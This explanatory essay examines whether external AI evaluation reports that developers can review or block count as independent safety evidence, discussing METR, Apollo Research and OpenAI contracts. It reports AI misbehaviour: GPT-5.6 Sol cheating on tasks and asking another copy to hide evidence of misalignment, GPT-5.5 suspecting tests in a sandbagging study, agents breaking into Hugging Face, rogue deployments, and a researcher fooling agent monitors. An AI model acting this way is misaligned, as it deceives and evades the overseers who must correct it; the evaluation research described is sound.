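# Whether developer-vetted external evaluation reports count as independent evidence of AI safety

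## What a developer-vetted report is and what it is asked to show

Developers, the companies that train large AI models, test their models before releasing them. Many also bring in external evaluators, outside organisations that run further tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and bad behaviour, such as deception. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against the people overseeing them, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. The developer summarises the evaluators' findings in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe its testing, and each evaluator may also publish its own report.

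A developer-vetted report is an external evaluation report that the model's developer had a contractual right to review before publication. An evaluator that tests a model before release sees information the developer wants to keep from competitors, so it first signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to share confidential information. Many of these contracts also let the developer read the evaluator's report before the public does, and some let the developer block its publication. Evaluators, developers and outside critics disagree about how much anyone can learn from such a report about a model's safety.

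### The report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The summary opened with an independence note explaining what control OpenAI had over the text. METR had worked under a standard NDA, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

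METR explained in a footnote that it and OpenAI informally understood the review as a check for confidential information and intellectual property, not as a judgment on METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic. It could publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked it from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. It still thought the exercise was well worth doing, and that it was reasonable for developers to check such reports for accidental leaks.

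The informal understanding is very different from the legal right, which in this case covered a good deal of material. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" variant, the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not trust any number from its own measurement because the model cheated so often on the test tasks. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Unless those scores were public by then, OpenAI could have blocked the report's main reassuring conclusion, or an alarming one drawn from the same material.

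### Rights to comment, to redact and to block

"Review" can mean any of three powers, and contracts often combine them.

A right to comment lets the developer respond to a draft, but the evaluator decides what to do with the response. METR gave developers something close to this right for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves up to run without human knowledge or permission. METR sent the four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice and not as a request for approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, the terms for its assessments of clinical AI systems, is a clearer example. The applicant supplies factual corrections but has no control over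 ratings or conclusions.

A right to redact lets the developer remove passages from a report but not block the rest. The companies in METR's pilot also had this right, over non-public facts about themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted a similar term in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but kept the freedom to tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Such a statement is a redaction notice. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a claim had little support to begin with or the developer removed its support.

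A right to block lets the developer prevent publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes an appendix of excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in research and academic publications only if OpenAI first reviews the publications and approves them in writing. OpenAI says this review is meant to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a broader ground for blocking publication than the one METR understood to apply to the Sol report, because disputes about whether a risk claim is accurate are often disputes about the conclusion. Another excerpt treats the contract's own terms as confidential, which on its face would require evaluators to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing them to readers.

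The right to block publication depends on which version of a model the evaluator tested. The excerpts define "Non-Public Models" as versions that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The outputs of those versions are confidential, as is any work the evaluator produced with them. Another excerpt exempts from confidentiality the results a researcher gets from a version OpenAI has made generally available. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, recorded the same distinction in OpenAI's practice around GPT-5. Evaluators needed approval to publish if they had tested the model before release under an NDA, but not if they had independently tested the deployed model.

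So an evaluator that dislikes its terms can wait for the release and run its tests again. This recovers only part of the work. Releasing a model does not release its earlier snapshots, the variants with safeguards removed or the developer's records of internal incidents, and these are often what an evaluator went inside to see. METR's own record suggests how rarely it has taken the outside route with the leading American developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer, including every one on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three with no company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers behind DeepSeek and Qwen. (Partnership does not by itself imply a right to block; the terms have varied.)

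### Four senses of "independent"

Nearly everyone involved uses the word "independent", but they mean different things by it. OpenAI applies it to testing in which outside teams make assessments using their own methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for full editorial control, no ownership by a developer, no other significant business with one and no payment that depends on the findings. It is an open letter from an industry group and has more than 100 signatories. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a set of assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 is not independent, mainly because OpenAI decides what the assessors may see and which staff they may question. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The disagreement is easier to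 follow if "independent" is split into four questions: who chose the tests, who paid, who controls access, and who controls the text.

METR ran its own suite of software tasks on Sol. It had much less freedom a year earlier, when it reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release publicly. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned further evaluations or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea, though someone who heard only that METR had reviewed gpt-oss could easily assume it had done both.

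OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models. It states that no payment depends on the results and that some assessors decline compensation. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free usage from developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators are likely to have that much funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many are small and can come to depend on regular contracts from one company. Banning payment for favourable findings does not remove the pressure on these evaluators, because it comes from their need for the next contract.

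The developer controls access to any model it has not released. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a later model, Astra, but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Even an evaluator that accepts no fee has future access to lose. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models, together with the free usage, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive, because a developer can influence today's evaluation through the prospect of access to the next model.

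Evaluation reports differ in how much control the developer has over the text. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had the final say over the content of the system card. At the other extreme, no developer sees the report before it is published. The Sol report falls in between because METR wrote it but OpenAI had to approve it.

On this accounting, METR was independent of OpenAI in its choice of tests, mostly independent in its funding, and dependent on OpenAI for access and for permission to publish. A yes-or-no answer about its independence would leave out most of that. Of the four factors, I think control of the text matters most for what the public can learn, because an evaluator that controls its text can report a narrow scope, a short deadline or an awkward funding arrangement, as SecureBio did with its four days. If the developer controls the text, it may also control whether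 readers hear about the other three factors.

### Evidence and certification

A report can be good evidence but useless as a certificate. Evidence is anything that should change how likely a reader thinks a claim is to be true, even slightly. Certification is a third party's assurance that a product or company meets a standard. Others can rely on this assurance without checking for themselves.

Developers' own descriptions do not clearly separate certifying a safety claim from adding evidence for it. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes such assessments as a way to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". OpenAI similarly writes of confirming claims or providing additional evidence for them. Confirming a claim comes close to certifying it, and is much stronger than adding evidence. In the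 voluntary document that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, according to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", without distinguishing between the two. Developers also get credit for external testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first in its Risk Assessment category partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing".

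METR has for years declined to be seen as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, the first models it worked on. It had worked under an NDA, with neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the findings to inform deployment decisions, and METR didn't have enough access for a proper evaluation. These are reasons not to rely on the work as oversight, but they don't make the test results worthless.

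The Sol report is likewise evidence but not certification. METR tested the model, explained why its measurement was unreliable, and disclosed a higher rate of detected cheating than it had found in any public model tested with the same setup. That should change a reader's beliefs about Sol. The report fails as certification because someone who relies on a certificate without checking needs to know that the certifier could have published the opposite verdict. OpenAI left METR's conclusions alone this time, but it was entitled to prevent publication of the opposite verdict wherever that verdict rested on non-public information.

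Certifying a model also requires a standard. In its gpt-oss review, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats a capability as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. Outside reviewers cannot certify that a model falls below a threshold they have not seen. Removing the approval clause from every contract would make the reports better evidence, but it would not give reviewers the standard they need.

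How much a vetted report is worth as evidence depends on three questions, one of which is what is missing from the published record. Companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know which developer it belongs to. The public therefore has no reliable way to count the evaluations that ended without a report.

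Another question is what restrains an evaluator from slanting its findings to keep a developer's goodwill. Most obviously, its reputation with everyone else might, but only if somebody could find out that the findings were slanted.

In the pilot, METR told readers about redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective call. Apollo Research began its own work at OpenAI in November 2026 under an agreement that it could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of that work, as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced. Readers who know the terms of an evaluation can give the report less weight, provided they have some idea of how much less it should get.

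## The case that a report the developer can block cannot certify safety

Some critics hold that no discount is large enough. On their view, a report that the developer could have blocked cannot certify a model as safe, however frankly its independence note describes the terms. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, makes the most sweeping version of the case in an essay on evaluation organisations, which the adviser thinks do more harm than good. Journalists, AI researchers and the evaluators themselves have supplied other parts. No single critic makes the whole argument, but at its strongest it goes like this:

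1. A developer with a right to block can keep unfavourable reports from the public, so the reports that appear may be a flattering selection.
2. The developer decides which evaluators get access, when, and on what terms, so an evaluator that wants to work with it again has a reason to be gentle.
3. The developer sets the scope of the evaluation, so nobody may have tested the most worrying question.
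4. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.
5. People treat a favourable report as a reason to let the developer carry on anyway, which leaves the public to prove that the model is dangerous.

The developer's right to block a report would be enough to keep it from certifying safety, as it was for the Sol report, even if everything else on the list were false. The limits of testing would also be enough on their own, whoever wrote the report. Dependence on access and narrow scope weaken a report as evidence, by amounts that vary from case to case. The claim about the burden of proof explains why the critics think it is dangerous to mistake a report for a certificate, but it doesn't affect whether a report certifies anything.

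### Unfavourable reports may be missing

METR's clarification that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude is the best early evidence for this premise. In an interview quoted by the ControlAI adviser, METR's chief executive said one reason was that its staff had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if they found something concerning. The absence of a warning from METR in 2023 therefore did not show that it had found nothing concerning.

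Contracts have changed since then, and the note on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a developer can hold a right to block without using it to alter conclusions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as of October 5, 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

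Another of Reuters' unnamed sources said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose a model learned to hide its reasoning because of an unusual training method. That method would be both a trade secret and the main evidence of the problem. A lawyer who removed only trade secrets from the report, in good faith, would still remove that evidence.

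None of these critics identifies a report that a developer blocked. This gap in their evidence is predictable, since a developer would have little reason to announce that it had blocked a report, and the contract might stop the evaluator from disclosing it.

### Access and the next invitation

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Independent evaluation therefore relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which can withdraw it with few consequences for themselves. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a blog post from about 2024, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in early 2023 but seemed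 to have had no special access since. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a state body, also tested models by voluntary agreement. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that the institute was failing to provide appropriate assurance that systems were safe, and called for statutory powers instead.

This dependence may change what evaluators publish. The ControlAI adviser reports that insiders said they could not say or do anything publicly against AI companies without losing access to the companies' models. This account is second-hand, and the essay does not identify the insiders or their employers or describe any case in which a company cut someone off. It is a reason to look for better evidence but should not carry much weight by itself.

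Some better evidence exists, but it is mostly about outside researchers rather than contracted evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research to say that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that third-party evaluators need developers' permission as well as access. It also notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test models in the public interest. The signatures show that many people took the risk seriously, but not how often developers retaliated.

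Anthropic's policy is more direct evidence of the incentive. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. Anthropic may have sensible reasons for this, since a new firm has not yet shown that it can protect secrets. But a new evaluator still has to build a good relationship with the company it evaluates before it gains control of its reports.

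An incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it. METR published its unflattering finding about Sol's cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the insiders' claim. Publishing it is consistent with a weaker reading, in which evaluators report what they measured but soften their wording or avoid campaigning against the companies. Readers would find softened wording much harder to detect.

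### Scope and the question nobody tested

An evaluator can report honestly on a test that doesn't establish whether a model is safe, as METR's work on GPT-4 shows. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, which METR's clarification quotes, that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer inputs and in some cases solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions' ability to seek power. According to the system card, a reliable judgment would require tests of the final model and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves. Even with complete editorial freedom, METR would have had no test results for the released model.

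METR has since done work that comes closer to an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level one of the paper's assurance scale. It also concludes that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist. Most evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They tend to assess the model rather than the organisation around it, and companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

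A developer can limit the scope of an evaluation just by limiting its time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), divides tests into tiers. Light automated tests take a few days but give low confidence that the evaluator has found the most advanced capabilities. Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and studies of how much the model helps people can take several weeks. A developer that allows only five days therefore rules out the most thorough tests, even if the contract lets the evaluator choose its own methods.

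Critics made the argument about scope against OpenAI's November 2026 announcement that four organisations had agreed to carry out embedded assessments, in which outside staff conduct evaluations while working inside the company. Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI said METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent researchers would ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

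Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees help outsiders find their blind spots, so an assessor that gets only the documents and people it requests may never learn about problems it didn't know to ask about.

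In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the attack, said embedded auditing would achieve its aims only with employee-level access. He thought OpenAI was quietly abandoning Sam Altman's promise to provide it. Korbak's role made him well informed, but he may be biased because OpenAI had recently fired him. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

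OpenAI has only partial control over scope. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within one large training run. METR can therefore look for problems OpenAI hasn't thought of, but only in that run and with the agreed access. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

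### Clean results and the burden of proof

The fourth premise has unusually good support because an evaluator that no developer pays concedes it. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as “safe.”" It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and took no responsibility for their release decisions. The AI Security Institute later explained that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

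An evaluator tests a model with particular prompts, tools and amounts of effort, and someone else may get more out of it by fine-tuning it or building better software around it. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated person could. It also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

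The model may also behave differently when tested. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that developers overstate the reliability of alignment assessments, which look for misbehaviour and hidden goals. Models probably recognise that they are being tested and could plausibly underperform on purpose. METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on similar assessments, though Redwood notes that METR was more uncertain about them than the developers were.

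All this rules out proof of safety, but some clean results are still stronger evidence than others. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* points out that a failure to find danger means more when the evaluator had deeper access than users will get. If specialists cannot make a model dangerous even with its safeguards switched off, ordinary users are less likely to manage it.

Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given this uncertainty, the ControlAI adviser thinks a company should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone before it continues. Evaluators instead assume that companies may proceed until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

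The burden of proof matters most when tests are weak. Suppose an evaluator spends a week on a model and finds nothing alarming. The developer could release the model under a rule that allows release unless someone has shown it to be dangerous, but would still need much more evidence under a rule that requires the developer to show that the model is safe first.

But evaluators did not choose the rule. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, in common-law countries at least, people who want an activity regulated already have to persuade legislators. The commenter compared this to the regulation of medicines. The United States gave its drug regulator much stronger powers in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, but earlier laws had laid the groundwork. On this account, evaluations help lay the groundwork for a rule that would put the burden on developers.

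This reply refutes the claim that evaluators moved the burden of proof, since developers never carried it in law. It does not refute the weaker claim that favourable reports make the existing arrangement more comfortable. Another commenter worried that non-specialists who are told a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe could become too complacent about later models. Neither the essay nor its critics measured whether evaluations have this effect. The adviser also asserts that evaluations drew money and people away from campaigns for regulation, but does not estimate how much would otherwise have gone there.

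### Laws, shared staff and personal ties

The essay claims that evaluations make sense only if laws require external audits and action when the results are worrying, and that no such laws exist. One commenter replied that laws do exist, naming the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and others. Another added that the EU's code of practice for the most capable models calls for external evaluations. Several argued that lawmakers find it easier to require evaluations once competent evaluators are available.

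A survey by Kalkar and colleagues shows how far US law supports this reply. The closest match is an Illinois law, passed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers but does not require any developer to use one. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia is studying whether the idea is feasible. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months, but it is only a bill.

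The claim that "there is no such regulation" is too strong and is becoming less true. For a report published in 2026, the adviser's point mostly holds in the United States, because developers there still invite outside evaluators largely by choice. A duty to undergo an audit would also meet only half of the essay's request, which included a duty to act on a bad result.

The adviser also charged that evaluators and developers draw on the same people. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind run or advise several evaluation organisations, staff move in both directions, and many know each other socially. One commenter replied that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they regulate, because few other people understand the work. The same commenter thought critics should point to decisions an evaluator got wrong, rather than infer bias from friendships and past employers. The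 adviser answered that associations can make bias more likely without proving it, and that outsiders have to use such evidence when organisations disclose so little.

Both are partly right. Kalkar and colleagues confirm that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, but the danger they describe is shared assumptions. People with the same training and friends may agree too readily about which risks deserve a test. That could distort an evaluation even if nobody changed a finding to please a company, so the usual evidence of bias would never appear. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that institutions plan for such bias in advance, as forensic laboratories have had to, rather than rely on credentials or good intentions.

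### Which premises depend on the right to block

A developer could give up its right to block the report and still give the evaluator access, or the evaluator could wait for release and test the public version without the developer's help. How well each of the critics' premises holds depends on which of these happens.

| Premise | Evaluator works inside the developer but publishes freely | Evaluator tests the released model alone |
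|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable reports may be missing | Only if the evaluator withholds them | Only if the evaluator withholds them |
| The evaluator has reason to be gentle | Still true | Weaker, though the developer can close accounts or threaten legal action |
| The developer sets the scope | Still true | Partly true, because the evaluator sees only what the public version exposes |
| Tests cannot show safety | Still true | Still true, usually with shallower access |
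| Favourable reports leave the burden on the public | Still true | Still true |

Only the premise about missing reports depends mainly on vetting. If the developer gave up its right to block reports, it could no longer choose which ones appear. Problems of access and scope would remain, though the evaluator could at least disclose them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before the review begins, and that the evaluator see as much as the developer's senior staff in similar roles. That would address scope more directly than any clause about publication.

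The critics are therefore right that a vetted report cannot certify safety, but with current methods, neither can an unvetted one. With a vetted report, the developer may also have influenced which findings the public sees, which is a reason to give it less weight as evidence.

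## The case that a vetted report is still evidence

Defenders of vetted reports can accept that such a report certifies nothing. They claim only that readers learn something about the model from it. METR, the best-known defender, told readers not to treat its report on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. It valued the exercise partly because METR and OpenAI could try out what a third-party evaluation should contain and how to run one, without first setting up a formal oversight relationship.

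OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum are more favorable toward outside testing, but they also present it as an addition to the developer's own work. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of its member companies' practices, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement.

### Review as the price of access

A developer has good reasons not to show an unreleased model to people who can publish whatever they like. Competitors could learn how the company trained it, and criminals could learn how to get past its safeguards. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release. If a safety question requires more access, it may also provide unpublished information or a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful.

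OpenAI gives two reasons for reviewing reports: confidentiality and accuracy. Confidentiality better justifies a right to block publication, because nobody can take back a trade secret once it is published, so the developer has to review the report beforehand. Factual mistakes are easier to correct, and a developer with only a right to comment could still point them out.

Defenders think developer review is worth accepting if the evaluator learns more from its access than the review removes from the report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which access added a lot. To test whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or do badly on a test on purpose, Apollo Research led it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause the developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so someone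 who saw only the answers would have reported no sandbagging.

But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The model may therefore have behaved well because it thought it was being tested, which is a reason to trust the clean result less. Apollo needed access to the reasoning to find this.

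METR's Frontier Risk Report relied even more on access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors, METR used the most capable internal models at four companies, private records of incidents and information about how the companies had built their models. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It said its access let it state the limit on the risk at the time without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

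For the same report, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very difficult to escape detection, because they have to reason in writing to do anything this hard. Nobody could have run this test on the public version of a model, and part of the published result was unflattering to Anthropic.

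However, outsiders can't check conclusions that rest on evidence they can't see. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such faults would probably also notice worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That inference is sensible if OpenAI shared a fair sample of what it found, but readers can't tell whether it did. METR also warned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring, and thought that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out.

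### Confirming the developer's work and testing it by other methods

How much an outside evaluator adds also depends on what it does with its access. The Frontier Model Forum calls an assessment confirmatory if the assessor examines the developer's own tests and reasoning. The assessor might rerun the tests to check the results. It might instead review the methods, such as whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge. Or it might review the whole argument that the evidence shows a model is safe.

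METR reviewed methods in its work on gpt-oss, whereas its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's whole argument that the risk of sabotage from two of its models was very low but not negligible.

An assessor can also test the model by methods of its own, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment. METR did this when it ran its software tasks on Sol. Adversarial testing, in which the assessor attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might, belongs here too. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5 in this way, as OpenAI recounts, and found a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. (The Forum has a third category, supplementation, for experts who lend a developer skills or staff it lacks. They are helping with internal tests more than checking them.)

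A reviewer who checks a developer's work can catch a bad inference but may also inherit the developer's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people who review methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. People who review a whole argument read about the safeguards the developer designed, but may learn little about how those safeguards perform under stress. An evaluator with its own methods is less likely to repeat the developer's errors, so its agreement with the developer is stronger evidence.

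OpenAI said it chose confirmation for gpt-oss because few outsiders had the infrastructure to retrain the model on a large scale, as someone trying to make it dangerous might. It changed its final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for not adopting their other recommendations.

The Forum's criteria for an effective assessment include independent judgment, appropriate access and recommendations the developer can act on, but not a right to publish. An assessment could therefore meet all the criteria and teach the developer a lot without informing the public. That may be enough for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but other people can use an assessment as evidence only if they can read about it.

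### An evaluator's stake in being believed

A developer goes to an outside evaluator partly because other people may trust the evaluator more than they trust the developer. They will stop trusting the evaluator if they catch it slanting its findings, and it would then have little to offer donors, governments or developers. METR says accurate and impartial assessments of companies are its highest priority, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Any evaluator could write that, so METR's conduct is better evidence of its impartiality.

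In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

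Anthropic continued to give METR access. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, then published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is evidence against the claim that evaluators lose access if they criticise a developer in public. But it is only one case, and METR is unusually well known and well funded. Anthropic has also said that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, so the case shows little about what happens when a developer has the right to block a finding it dislikes.

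### Caveats that let readers discount

Defenders reply that readers don't need to assume the evaluator is free of pressure. If the evaluator publishes the limits of its work and of its independence, readers can decide how much to rely on its findings.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators state what claim they tested and what evidence they have that the result is valid. They should say, for example, whether the model cheated, refused tasks, had seen the answers before or underperformed on purpose. They should also describe the tools and computing budget they gave the model, since both can change its score.

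METR did much of this for Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the tasks on which Sol had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
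| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR could have published only the first figure and truthfully said it had followed its usual method. Readers would have had a fairly precise estimate that METR did not trust. With all three figures, they can see that the test could not establish how capable the model was.

An evaluator can also say which conclusions depend on private evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. It also said it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the public document. Readers can treat the marked conclusions as testimony from METR and the others as arguments they can check.

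OpenAI's recommendations cover the test and the model but not the evaluator's contract with the developer. OpenAI does not ask evaluators to disclose who approved the report or what the developer could have removed, and it asks for technical details only as far as security and confidentiality concerns allow. An evaluator could follow all of this guidance without including an independence note like the one METR wrote for Sol.

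Even with such a note, readers of the Sol report had to rely on METR's informal understanding with OpenAI, which METR could not have enforced. They don't know what OpenAI would have done with a more damaging report, so it is hard to decide how much to discount this one.

### How a misleading report might come to light

If an evaluator misrepresents a model, other people's tests may expose it. Other researchers can run their own evaluations once the developer releases the model, and several evaluators may test it before then. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators who had studied the same question might notice if one of them reported unusually mild results.

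But two honest evaluators can get very different results. OpenAI reports that METR first measured a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then lowered it to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. In one set of hacking tests, the AI Security Institute got up to 59% better performance from a model by letting it process ten times as much text. So a worse result from a second evaluator does not show that the first one slanted its findings. The Frontier Model Forum also says that evaluators lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. Later tests are more likely to expose a false statement about a specific, repeatable result than a generous interpretation.

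Someone with only the released version of Sol also couldn't check whether OpenAI had given METR a complete account of its internal incidents. The public could find out only if someone from OpenAI spoke out or an investigator had access to the records.

Staff do sometimes speak out, as Tomek Korbak did after OpenAI fired him. But the precautions that protect secrets also leave fewer people able to expose a misleading report. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, so few of their colleagues would know enough to object if those researchers softened a finding.

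### Money from people other than developers

Defenders of METR can also point out that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses those made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a charitable funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

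These sources have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR (2025) told donors in November that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Its commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 were more than four times the 2024 award.

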